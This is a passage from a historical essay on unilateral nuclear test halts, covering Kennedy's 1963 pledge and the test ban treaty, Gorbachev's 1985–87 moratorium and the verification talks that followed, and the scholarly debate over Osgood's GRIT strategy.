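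Yemen is a similar case. After a civil war there had drawn in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, the United Nations secretary-general, U Thant, planned to send observers to the border. An earlier newspaper report, *Russian Proposals On Peace-Keeping*, describes how the Soviet Union suddenly demanded, on the Saturday before Kennedy's speech, that the Security Council review the whole matter first. The Soviet Union dropped this demand the following Tuesday, and Press' *U.N. Observers To Go To Yemen* (1963) reported on 13 June that it had said it would not object. It did not give up much by withdrawing an objection it had raised only three days earlier.

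The hot line, a direct link between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis, was well advanced by June. American officials had proposed it in 1962, Soviet negotiators had accepted the idea in April 1963, and Kennedy mentioned "the proposed arrangement" in his speech. The friendlier mood may have helped with the last details, but the agreement cannot count as reciprocation.

The Soviet Union was not showing restraint when it bought American wheat in 1963, although the sale is sometimes listed as the high point of that autumn. It needed the grain because its harvest had failed, and it had already arranged a large purchase from Canada in September. Kennedy did relax American trade policy by approving sales worth about $250 million, which would have been harder a year earlier.

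### Ten days in Moscow

The treaty is the most important item in the table. In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He linked the offer to a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

Kennedy sent W. Averell Harriman, an under secretary of state and former wartime ambassador to Moscow, and Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham. They met Khrushchev in his Kremlin office on the afternoon of 15 July and settled the main question almost at once. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened by refusing all inspections, even the two or three a year he had accepted before. Khrushchev would still allow automatic seismic stations, called "black boxes", and would still sign a complete ban without inspectors. He was also ready to sign a ban in three environments because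 it needed no inspectors.

Harriman replied that American scientists still thought inspection necessary for underground tests and that arguing about it would be pointless. Both he and Hailsham said that their governments would prefer a complete ban but would accept the limited one. Harriman assured Khrushchev that the United States did not want inspectors in order to spy, and Khrushchev compared this to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev said the cat would wait for him to turn his head.

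Khrushchev then also asked for the non-aggression pact, a freeze on military budgets at about the 1963 level, and control posts at railway junctions, ports and airfields to guard against surprise attack. Harriman and Hailsham steered the talks back to testing. Khrushchev's draft also treated France as an original party to the treaty, although no French official was present, and he soon agreed to leave France out. Negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July.

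That afternoon Khrushchev also told his visitors that both sides had already tested enough and could go on building up their forces without more tests. He said the ban would reassure the public about fallout but would not stop the arms race. He repeated the last point publicly on 26 July, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War*.

Khrushchev still gave something up by signing the treaty, because it allowed only underground tests, where Soviet designers were behind. The Soviet Union had held only two by then, while the United States had held dozens. According to James Goodby, who worked on the negotiations at the State Department, the Soviet side had earlier resisted exempting underground tests partly because it thought the Americans and British would have a technical advantage in them. Accepting the exemption was a larger sacrifice than the bombers, so it matters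 a great deal whether Kennedy's speech influenced that decision.

### Etzioni's reading

In his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment", Etzioni treated June to November 1963 as a partial real-world test of his theory of gradualism, which resembled Osgood's. He had no doubt that the Soviet Union had answered a limited American gesture with gestures of its own, and that tension had fallen far enough for the two to negotiate. Most of the steps mattered more psychologically than militarily, as he had theorized.

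He also tried to explain why the exchange slowed that autumn. In passages that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, he wrote that Western hopes for further Soviet-American measures were "running too high" and that the psychological mood was getting out of hand. The allies, above all West Germany, objected more and more bitterly. With an election coming, the administration did not seem to want further deals with Moscow.

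In Etzioni's account, the Soviet Union also offered more in return than Washington wanted. Critics of unilateral steps had not foreseen this difficulty, having warned that the Soviets would accept an American concession and give nothing back. Soviet leaders began making their own proposals, which the Americans had to answer or else spoil the new mood. Refusing the non-aggression pact would look unfriendly, but accepting it would alarm the West Germans, who feared that any such pact would amount to recognising East Germany. Osgood had advised the initiator to leave the form of the answer open, and this difficulty was one drawback of doing so.

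McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that the president had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Osgood had wanted a planned series of initiatives. If Bundy was right, Kennedy improvised the autumn proposals, and it is less surprising that they ran out.

Matthew Bunn argues in the Belfer Center article that Etzioni missed further steps under Lyndon Johnson, who became president after Kennedy's assassination on 22 November. The two sides made matching reductions in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe, and the production of material for nuclear weapons. Johnson and Khrushchev announced the cuts in production on the same day in April 1964. The exchange thus outlived Kennedy by several months, though the later steps were modest and the two governments worked out the 1964 announcement jointly in advance.

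### Did Kennedy know Osgood's book?

Writers who admire GRIT often suggest that Kennedy was applying it. Bunn states that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's 1962 book, but gives no source. Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told an interviewer or correspondent in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT. This does not settle the matter, because Kennedy could have read the book without telling him. But if the book had shaped a policy on nuclear weapons, Bundy should have known.

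The known history of the speech also points to Cousins and Sorensen rather than Osgood. Cousins wanted Kennedy to create "a whole new context for the pursuit of peace", which is close to Osgood in spirit, but a peace activist could easily have thought of it without him. Osgood's influence on the speech is best treated as unproven unless better evidence appears. The events of 1963 bear on his theory in the same way whether or not Kennedy had read him.

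### Talks that had already begun

The diplomacy came before the speech, which is a more serious problem for Etzioni's reading. On 15 April 1963, eight weeks before it, Kennedy and Macmillan sent Khrushchev a joint letter, which the State Department cabled to its Moscow embassy for delivery. The text is in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

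The two leaders pointed out how far the dispute over inspections had narrowed. The West had come down from about twenty a year to seven, and the Soviet Union was offering three. They suggested that a quota covering several years might be easier to agree on than an annual one. They also said that neither side had moved because neither wanted to give ground on the number without a finished treaty in return. To break the deadlock, they offered to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow with authority to speak for them.

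The American and British ambassadors delivered Kennedy and Macmillan's joint letter on 24 April. Khrushchev did not warm to it at first, but he agreed to receive the envoys before Kennedy's speech of 10 June, which announced the agreement. The speech therefore did not cause the Moscow talks. Macmillan deserves some credit for the talks, since he had been pressing for a test ban since Eisenhower's time.

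Other tensions were easing. On 26 April Khrushchev told Harriman that Berlin was "no longer a source of any trouble", according to a record that Wenger and Suri cite. He had used the quarrel over Berlin to justify breaking the moratorium in 1961.

### Cuba and China

Wenger and Suri explain the thaw of 1963 with hardly any reference to unilateral gestures. In their account, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 taught Kennedy and Khrushchev how easily a confrontation could slip out of their control. Their allies were also becoming harder to manage. France and China were pursuing their own nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union feared that West Germany would follow. The superpowers came to share an interest in preserving the status quo, which a test ban served by making it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons.

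Soviet officials also pointed to the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly that autumn, the Soviet delegation credited the better atmosphere to the end of the crisis and to the treaty. It did not list Kennedy's speech as a cause. An essay in The New York Review of Books likewise put the shock of the crisis first, and added Khrushchev's "political desperation" to escape the cost of the arms race.

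The crisis explains why both leaders wanted an agreement, but it explains less well why they reached one in July. Negotiators kept quarrelling about inspections for months after the crisis. In early April, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a letter, which Wenger and Suri call rude, complaining that Washington treated the Soviet Union as a second-class power.

The Soviet quarrel with China fits the timing better. The two communist parties had argued for years over whether communists could live peacefully with the West. On 14 June, four days after Kennedy's speech, the Chinese leadership sent Moscow an open letter attacking the whole Soviet position. In July a Chinese delegation that included Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow for talks, which were failing as Harriman's succeeded. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the test ban negotiations quotes Harriman's cable of 18 July, in which he wrote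 that this battle was Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" and that Khrushchev hoped to get so many countries to sign the ban that China would be alone in refusing. On 27 July Harriman told reporters it was "fairly plain" that Khrushchev wanted to show the Chinese that coexistence could produce results (Realtime1960s' *Harriman Nuclear Test Ban Received in Moscow With Real Rejoicing*).

Kennedy was also thinking about China, and had told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. When Harriman raised the subject on 15 July, Khrushchev looked round the table and asked where China was, and he would not discuss the idea.

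### Leaving out the underground tests

The argument about inspectors had blocked a treaty since 1958. The negotiators never resolved it, but dropped the ban on underground tests that had caused it. A ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the oceans left nothing important for inspectors to do.

The Western governments had offered a similar ban in 1959 and 1961. On 27 August 1962 they proposed a full draft, and Harriman gave the Soviet side copies of it again in Moscow. Their willingness was public knowledge. Two days after the speech, a New Zealand newspaper report, *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*, quoted the New York Herald Tribune's view that the United States and Britain would accept even an unpoliced ban that excluded underground tests. The Herald Tribune considered the prospects for a treaty poor. Khrushchev therefore only had to accept an offer he had been rejecting for four years.

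It is unclear why Khrushchev, who was still rejecting a limited ban out of hand in late spring, had changed his mind by 2 July. Kennedy's speech and the Chinese letter both came in that interval. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that Khrushchev told Harriman on 26 July that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, and that he hoped Kennedy would build on it. He had also cited the speech in public statements before the negotiations opened. But he was praising the positions Kennedy had taken towards the Soviet Union, and his surviving remarks do not dwell on the pledge to stop atmospheric tests.

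The speech probably helped bring about the treaty. Khrushchev was about to sign an agreement with a country that his Chinese critics called incurably aggressive, and Kennedy had given him a text he could print in Izvestia and point to. This would have been useful even if Khrushchev was already leaning towards a limited ban because of China. It is harder to credit the halt itself. If Kennedy had given the same speech without it, the envoys would still have gone to Moscow, with the same 1962 draft to fall back on and the same reasons on both sides to accept it. The pledge fitted the treaty well because it covered the one kind of testing that both governments could give up without inspectors. That made it a sensible first step, but the treaty may have come from the same conditions as the pledge rather than from the pledge itself.

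Horowitz's caution against crediting unilateral action with every easing of tension therefore applies here, but 1963 still supports Osgood's argument better than 1958 does. Kennedy's halt lasted until a treaty replaced it. The Soviet Union responded within days, though it gave up little, and neither side used the halt to hide preparations for a new series of atmospheric tests.

### From a pledge to a treaty

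In *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, his televised address to the country, Kennedy distinguished the treaty from the moratorium that had collapsed in 1961. He said the treaty was "not a unilateral moratorium" but a "specific and solemn legal obligation". He added that the United States could still test underground and could stay ready to test in the atmosphere if others did.

These assurances helped secure the treaty's ratification. Opposition from the Joint Chiefs in the Senate hearings could have defeated it, but they approved it on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests and better means of detecting Soviet ones. Kennedy had already told a news conference on 1 August that underground testing would continue, Realtime1960s reported. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October.

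The treaty soon restricted the United States more than the June pledge would have. China exploded its first bomb, in the atmosphere, on 16 October 1964, and France began atmospheric tests in the South Pacific in 1966. Either event would have freed the United States to resume testing under the pledge, but the treaty required it to withdraw formally first. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union withdrew, and neither has tested in the atmosphere since 1962. China went on to hold 22 more atmospheric tests, the last of them in 1980, and France held about 50 in the Pacific.

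The treaty did much to reduce fallout but much less to slow the arms race. After 1963 the United States conducted more than 700 underground tests, and the Soviet Union, which had done almost no underground testing before, conducted nearly 500. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their weapons because it made underground testing routine. Once the tests no longer spread fallout around the world, most of the public pressure to end them disappeared.

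The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making tests much more expensive. In the same article, the State Department concedes that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development but values it as a precedent for later agreements.

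The limited test ban treaty removed much of the reason for negotiating a complete ban. Harriman had called it a first step towards a comprehensive treaty, but more than thirty years passed before governments signed one. Still, the limited treaty was not to blame for all the underground tests that followed. Both governments had wanted to keep improving their weapons, and without a treaty they would probably have tested in the air as well.

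## Gorbachev's test moratorium of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985. In a long letter to Ronald Reagan dated 10 June, he proposed that all the nuclear powers stop testing. The proposal took up a few lines. Gorbachev gave far more space to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's research programme for a missile shield, which he described as a plan to put offensive weapons in space. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, George Shultz wrote that at first glance the letter contained nothing particularly new.

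By then both countries tested only underground. A treaty they had signed in 1974 limited weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and a 1976 companion treaty set the same limit for explosions used in mining and construction. The United States had ratified neither, though both governments said they were keeping to the limit. Talks on a complete ban had stopped in 1980.

A private American group, the Center for Defense Information, proposed halting tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. After the State Department turned down its proposal for a test ban in December 1984, the group wrote to Moscow. The Soviet government accepted the date in April 1985 but said it might cancel the halt if Washington did not join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. In July Gorbachev dropped that condition, making the initiative unilateral.

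Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 28 July and announced the test halt publicly the next day. The Soviet diplomat Safronchuk (1985) passed the announcement to the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Gorbachev said he wanted to set a good example and called on the United States to stop testing on the same day as the Soviet Union. He did not say how either side would check that the other had stopped. He later renewed the halt several times.

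| Announced | Halt to last until | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 1985 | 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States stopped | American tests continued |
| 15 January 1986 | 31 March 1986 | The United States tested on 22 March |
| 29 March 1986 | The first American test after 31 March | The United States tested on 10 April |
| 14 May 1986 | 6 August 1986 | American tests continued |
| 18 August 1986 | 1 January 1987 | American tests continued |
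| 18 December 1986 | The first American test of 1987 | The United States tested on 3 February, the Soviet Union on 26 February |

The Soviet Union went almost nineteen months without a test. The United States carried out more than 20 in that time, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute (Bidgood and Revill, 2026).

The halt nearly ended in April 1986. Gorbachev had said on television that it would last only until the next American test, and after that test the Soviet government declared itself free to resume. Before any Soviet test took place, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine, and Gorbachev extended the halt in his televised address about the accident. Not all historians count this as a separate renewal, but of the extensions it departed most clearly from tit-for-tat, because the United States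 had just tested.

### Why Washington refused

Reagan had settled his policy on a complete test ban three years before Gorbachev's offer. In August 1982 he signed a secret directive, now in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)* folder, which kept a complete ban as a long-term goal but ruled out negotiating one for now. The directive called testing "indispensable to a credible nuclear deterrent" and raised doubts about whether the United States could detect cheating. But Reagan's advisers also thought a ban could favour the Soviet Union even if Moscow kept to it, and better inspection would not have met that objection.

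The policy was also hard to reopen. On 13 August 1985, two National Security Council staff members warned that disputes between departments over testing had been among the most heated in four and a half years of arms control work. They urged special care in raising the subject again.

Many officials also remembered that Khrushchev had ended the earlier moratorium in 1961. Jack Matlock, the council's Soviet specialist, wrote in his memoirs that they were determined "never to be taken in again". The White House made the same point publicly on 19 December 1985, recalling the intense series of Soviet tests that followed the broken halt (Reagan Library, 1985).

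The comparison was weaker than it sounded, because the long American delay in 1961 and 1962 had affected atmospheric tests, which the 1963 treaty had since banned. The United States had resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, and in 1985 it had a busy underground test site in Nevada. A mutual halt of five months would hardly have left it unprepared, though one of several years might have.

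Reagan also believed that the Soviet Union was giving up nothing, and told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do". Eisenhower had complained similarly about Soviet timing in 1958. Reagan's complaint had some basis, because several Soviet tests came close together in June and July 1985. But figures that Russia released in the 1990s show only about ten Soviet explosions that year, all before the halt, compared with 27 in 1984. The Soviet Union also carried out 23 tests in 1987, so its designers clearly had more to do. A government that has finished its programme for the year can easily stop for five months, but this explains much less about a halt that lasted nineteen months.

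The two countries were at different stages in building new weapons. In 1981 Reagan had begun a large programme that included a new bomber, the MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. Soviet modernisation had started in the late 1970s and was slowing down. Bidgood and Revill cite the weapons researcher Pavel Podvig's finding that Moscow began only one new strategic programme in the 1980s. In their summary of 13 August, the council staff complained that Soviet moratoria "impact asymmetrically and adversely" on American forces.

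In public, Reagan said the United States would join a permanent ban once it had caught up with Moscow, as NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985) reported. His staff quickly explained that he was not proposing anything new. The United States was probably not behind overall, since it had held many more tests and was developing very accurate missiles. But a halt would have interrupted more work in America than in the Soviet Union, whichever side was ahead. The Soviet Union had left the earlier moratorium in 1961 partly because it feared remaining behind, and Reagan used a similar fear as a reason not to join this one.

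The Strategic Defense Initiative gave the administration another reason to keep testing. Some scientists in the programme hoped to use a nuclear explosion to power an X-ray beam that could destroy missiles in flight. On 28 December 1985, four days before the Soviet halt was due to expire, the United States tested such a device under the Nevada desert in an explosion called Goldstone, Time reported. A test ban would have stopped this work, but much of the rest of the programme did not need nuclear explosions.

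American officials suspected that this was the purpose of the Soviet offer. By the following March, some experts thought that Gorbachev had failed to stop the programme directly and was now trying to stop the tests it needed, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets shift arms tactics* (1986). They were at least partly right. A Soviet paper prepared for the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 listed ways that limits on testing could hold back American directed-energy and space weapons. The halt could still have been sincere, because governments often want an agreement partly for the limits it puts on the other side. But Reagan had already decided not to trade the programme for Soviet arms cuts, and he was even less likely to give up part of it for a halt that Moscow could end at will.

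### The letter and the announcement

American officials also objected to how Gorbachev announced the halt, calling it a "grandstand call" because he had made it public one day after writing to Reagan. Matlock later described this as the usual Soviet procedure when Moscow did not expect an agreement.

A draft reply to Gorbachev, in the Reagan Library's *1985 Correspondence* folder, said that Reagan had learned of the public announcement "with regret and some surprise". It proposed that each leader name a representative to discuss testing in private. Matlock sent the draft to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, on 20 August in case it was wanted. There is no evidence that Reagan signed it.

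*Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (Matlock, 1985) shows that the White House had been planning to invite Soviet experts to Nevada since at least 18 July. When Gorbachev's letter arrived, officials rushed to publish the invitation as "a counter to the Soviet ploy". Reagan's spokesman, Larry Speakes, read it to reporters on 29 July, shortly before Gorbachev's announcement came out. TASS, the Soviet news agency, dismissed the invitation as a distraction. Each government had made its offer in private, published it almost at once, and accused the other of propaganda.

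Those who complained about short notice also overlooked Gorbachev's letter of 10 June, which privately suggested a moratorium seven weeks before he announced one. The Americans had shown little interest. Bidgood and Revill recommend that governments discuss such steps privately before going public, and a longer conversation might have made Reagan's officials less suspicious. It probably would not have changed their answer, given the 1982 directive. Osgood advised announcing a step publicly in advance, and Gorbachev did so eight days before the moratorium began.

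The Nevada invitation was a kind of unilateral initiative, although it did not limit testing. In the statement Speakes read (Reagan Library, 1985), the White House said that Soviet experts could bring any instruments they liked to measure the yield of an American test, with no conditions attached. Reagan wanted a reliable way to check the 150-kiloton limit before he would ask the Senate to ratify the treaties of 1974 and 1976. Gorbachev answered on 12 September that continuing to test, even "in the presence of somebody's observers", was still an arms race. He was right that the visit would not reduce testing, but refusing it made it easier for Washington to argue that he was not serious about verification.

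### Inspectors, cables and seismometers

To address American doubts about verification, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 5 December 1985 that American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt. Khrushchev had refused all inspections in 1963, and Time noted that Soviet leaders had kept foreigners away from their most sensitive military sites throughout 25 years of negotiations. In mid-December, 46 senators, twelve of them Republicans, urged Reagan to resume talks on a test ban. Reagan sent Gorbachev a letter that White House aides called conciliatory, and he suggested that experts meet.

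Reagan did not change his mind about the halt. On 23 December he signed another directive, quoted by Bidgood and Revill, in which he wrote that as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests". He had held this position since 1982. The offer of inspection had dealt with one American objection, but Reagan would have kept testing even without that objection.

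The two governments also wanted verification for different purposes. In March 1986 Reagan offered to show Soviet experts an American system called CORRTEX. Operators lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Electrical pulses show how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave and so the yield. The method works well for checking that an announced test stays under 150 kilotons, but it can't find a secret test because the inspectors have to know where the bomb is and put a cable beside it.

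Policing a complete test ban requires seismometers, which can detect unannounced explosions. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up monitoring stations near both countries' main test sites. Thomas Cochran, a physicist, led the American side. His counterpart was Yevgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice-president and an adviser to Gorbachev. In July a small American team installed its first instruments at Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, and two more stations followed.

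With no Soviet tests to record in 1986, the stations recorded earthquakes and background noise. These recordings were still useful because an explosion's measured magnitude depends on the rock its waves travel through. A 150-kiloton test registers at about magnitude 5.7 in Nevada but about 6.1 at Semipalatinsk, where the rock is colder and harder. In Nevada, a magnitude of 6.1 would indicate a bomb of well over 400 kilotons. For years American analysts corrected too little for this difference, and the administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit. As with the miscounted earthquakes of 1959, the evidence for suspecting Moscow came partly from an error in American seismology.

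The stations showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners with sensitive equipment work near a secret site without any agreement from Washington. But when Soviet tests resumed in 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each one. A treaty would have needed to keep the stations recording continuously and give governments the right to demand an inspection if the stations detected something suspicious.

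### The pressure in Congress

Gorbachev had more success with Congress than with the White House. In January 1985, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives had introduced a resolution asking Reagan to submit the two unratified treaties to the Senate and open negotiations on a complete ban. *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the resolution's supporters were drawing encouragement from a Soviet announcement designed to exploit the Hiroshima anniversary. The House passed the resolution, which did not bind the president, by 268 votes to 148 in February 1986.

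In August 1986 the House went further, voting 234 to 155 to add a clause to the annual defence bill that would have cut off money for tests above one kiloton for a year, as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them and accepted monitoring on its territory. The Republican-controlled Senate passed only a non-binding call for ratification and new talks, by 64 votes to 35.

The House's clause was the closest the United States came to reciprocating. It would have stopped nearly all useful weapons tests if it had become law, and it depended on Soviet restraint. The House probably would not have passed it while the Soviet Union was testing, although American support for a nuclear weapons freeze had been growing since the early 1980s.

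House Democrats had dropped the clause by October because Reagan was about to meet Gorbachev at Reykjavik in Iceland, and they did not want to appear to be limiting his freedom to negotiate. In return, Reagan promised to send the 1974 and 1976 treaties to the Senate. He did so in January 1987, but asked that they not take effect until he had better means of verifying them. The House passed another limit on testing later that year, but the Senate rejected it.

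### The cost in Moscow

By the summer of 1986 Gorbachev had to defend the halt at home. On 18 August he told Soviet television viewers that the decision to extend it had not been easy. He acknowledged a "tone of alarm" in letters from citizens who feared for the country's security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986). He had already gone on television once that year to answer such fears.

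U.S. government analysts monitoring Soviet media thought Gorbachev was under real pressure. In a report of 20 August 1986, held in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder, they noted that the party leadership had summoned senior editors and propaganda officials the day after the speech to tell them how to present the decision. Most of the leaders at the meeting dealt with domestic affairs, which suggested that the party was worried about opinion at home.

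The analysts also collected public remarks from the Soviet side. General Nikolai Chervov, an arms control spokesman for the General Staff, said on Hungarian radio in June that a country which stops testing while its rival continues "falls significantly behind", but he thought the political benefits were greater. A month earlier Aleksandr Bovin, a newspaper commentator, said on Soviet television that he was not very sure "our military comrades are happy about it".

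These remarks call for some caution, because Moscow wanted foreigners to be impressed by the sacrifice it was making, and a general speaking on Hungarian radio knew that Western analysts were listening. But the television speeches and the editors' meeting were aimed at a Soviet audience. They suggest that the halt had become a greater sacrifice as the American tests went on, and so a better signal of Gorbachev's intentions than it had been in August 1985. Reagan's officials had formed their view of the halt in its first few days, when the sacrifice was smallest, and they gave the same reasons for refusing in 1986 as in 1985.

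Osgood never said how long an initiator should continue if its rival doesn't respond. Gorbachev continued for almost nineteen months. On 18 December 1986 the Soviet government announced that it would test again after the first American test of the new year, and on 26 February 1987 it set off a bomb at Semipalatinsk.

### The Joint Verification Experiment and the treaties of 1990

American and Soviet nuclear testing experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin "full-scale, stage-by-stage negotiations", starting with verification of the 1974 and 1976 treaties. In January 1988 specialists from each country visited the other's test site.

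The Joint Verification Experiment followed that summer. On 17 August 1988 the United States exploded a bomb in Nevada while Soviet scientists measured it, and on 14 September the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk while Americans did the same. Each side used its own version of the cable method close to the bomb and compared the result with readings from distant seismometers. American analysts could then check their estimates of Soviet yields against a direct measurement. Negotiators wrote the new inspection rules into protocols, and both treaties took effect in December 1990, more than sixteen years after the first was signed.

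Bidgood and Revill think that Gorbachev's halt helped revive discussion of testing limits and so prepared the way for these agreements. This is plausible, because the experts' meetings began during the halt, when Reagan was under pressure from Congress to show that he was doing something. But the agreements look much more like Reagan's own proposals. In September 1984 he had proposed that experts visit each other's sites to measure yields, and the 1988 experiment consisted of two nuclear explosions with foreign observers, the arrangement that Gorbachev had called an arms race in 1985. The treaties left both countries free to test below 150 kilotons. The United States had therefore not matched the Soviet halt with any restraint of its own, and the Soviet Union had accepted the American plan.

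### Was there a link to the missile treaty?

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty was indirectly connected to the test halt, though admirers of the halt sometimes count the treaty among its results.

Gorbachev renewed the halt on 15 January 1986 as part of a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. The first stage included removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev's staff drafted the plan in secret. Some of the drafters expected Washington to reject it and hoped at least for a propaganda gain. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the 1987 INF Treaty to this plan and to a change in Soviet military thinking that began in the 1970s, when General Staff planners concluded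 that nobody could win a nuclear war in Europe.

Reagan took the abolition plan more seriously than the test halt. Some of his advisers wanted to call the plan a publicity stunt, but he wrote in his diary, "I said no", according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). In his answer of 22 February, he took up only the part about intermediate-range missiles. He could consistently welcome abolition while refusing to stop testing, because he believed a country must test its weapons for as long as it depends on them.

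After Reykjavik, the main obstacle to a missile treaty was Gorbachev's insistence on linking it to limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative. He dropped the link on 28 February 1987, two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Moscow also accepted much larger cuts than the United States, because it had more missiles to destroy. The breakthrough therefore came from Soviet concessions in the negotiations, just after the test halt had failed.

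The halt may have had more influence on inspection. The missile treaty allowed inspectors from each country to visit the other's bases and to watch the gates of a missile factory. Gorbachev had first offered to admit American inspectors in December 1985 to win support for his test halt, and American seismologists had been working in Kazakhstan since July 1986, so by 1987 his officials had some experience of admitting foreigners. It is hard to say how much the halt contributed, because other talks, including a conference on European security in Stockholm, also moved the Soviet Union toward accepting inspection.

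### The argument over GRIT

Alan Collins's 1998 article on Gorbachev is the best-known argument that GRIT helped end the Cold War. Collins argued that Soviet persistence with the halt despite American resistance "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion". Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman had made a more limited claim in 1990, that the halt improved the Soviet Union's image with the American public, the allies and a few of Reagan's officials. Bidgood and Revill quote both works to support their view that the halt helped relations in the long run.

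Gorbachev's conduct followed several of Osgood's rules. He announced the halt in advance, explained it as a way to slow the arms race, began it on the date he had given, and continued it while the United States tested. The halt was also one of a series of unilateral steps. He had paused the deployment of new missiles in Europe in April 1985, and in December 1988 he promised the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men.

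In other ways Gorbachev departed from Osgood's advice. Osgood had recommended leaving the form of the response open, but Gorbachev asked the Americans for a test halt of their own, the response they were least willing to give. He also attached a deadline to each renewal, so every extension carried a warning that Soviet tests might resume.

Richard Bitzinger doubted that GRIT deserved the credit. He asked in the title of a 1994 article whether arms control had succeeded between 1985 and 1989 because of Gorbachev's unilateral actions or in spite of them. The history of the test halt gives his doubts considerable support. The United States kept testing throughout, and the agreements that followed came out of negotiations in which the Soviet Union mostly moved towards American positions.

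A defender of GRIT can reply that earlier gestures made those negotiations possible, because Western leaders would not have believed Gorbachev's concessions without them. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) takes a view close to this, describing the end of the Cold War as a story of growing trust. But it is hard to show that the test halt produced any of this trust. Between 1985 and 1988 Gorbachev also held four summits with Reagan, released the dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile and began to withdraw Soviet troops from Afghanistan. Any of these could have persuaded a suspicious American official, and most were harder to dismiss as propaganda than the test halt.

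Other scholars think the argument is too narrow. In *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), Jason Ralph accepted that GRIT helped end the military conflict but objected that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. Collins (1999), in *Reply*, was puzzled by the charge that his argument hindered lasting peaceful relations between states, because he thought strategies like GRIT helped build them. The historian Jeremi Suri, in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, gives weight to both the two leaders and the economic and social changes that neither controlled.

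The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that American officials heeded critics of the arms race more than they later admitted. His account fits the test halt better than an explanation based on trust between governments. The halt barely moved Reagan, but it gave his opponents in Congress a Soviet example to cite, and they came close to limiting American tests by law. Its influence came through public opinion rather than the rival leader's beliefs, as it had in 1958, when Dulles worried about America's "moral isolation".

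The test halt alone supports Bitzinger's case more than Collins's. The troop cuts of 1988 are better evidence for Collins, because Western governments could count the divisions and tanks as they left Eastern Europe, and Moscow could not send them back as quickly as it could resume testing.

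## The test halts of the 1990s and how they stand today

The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990. On 5 October 1991, Gorbachev declared a one-year halt as part of his response to an American initiative that did not cover testing. By August 1996, all five established nuclear powers had stopped testing.

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush said on television that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. He said it would do so whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Gorbachev replied with his own pledges eight days later. Historians call the two sets the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

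### What Bush and Gorbachev gave up

Bush promised to destroy all American nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground missiles, about 2,100 in total. He removed tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, took bombers and some older long-range missiles off alert, and cancelled several new missiles. He kept the nuclear bombs that American aircraft carried in Europe.

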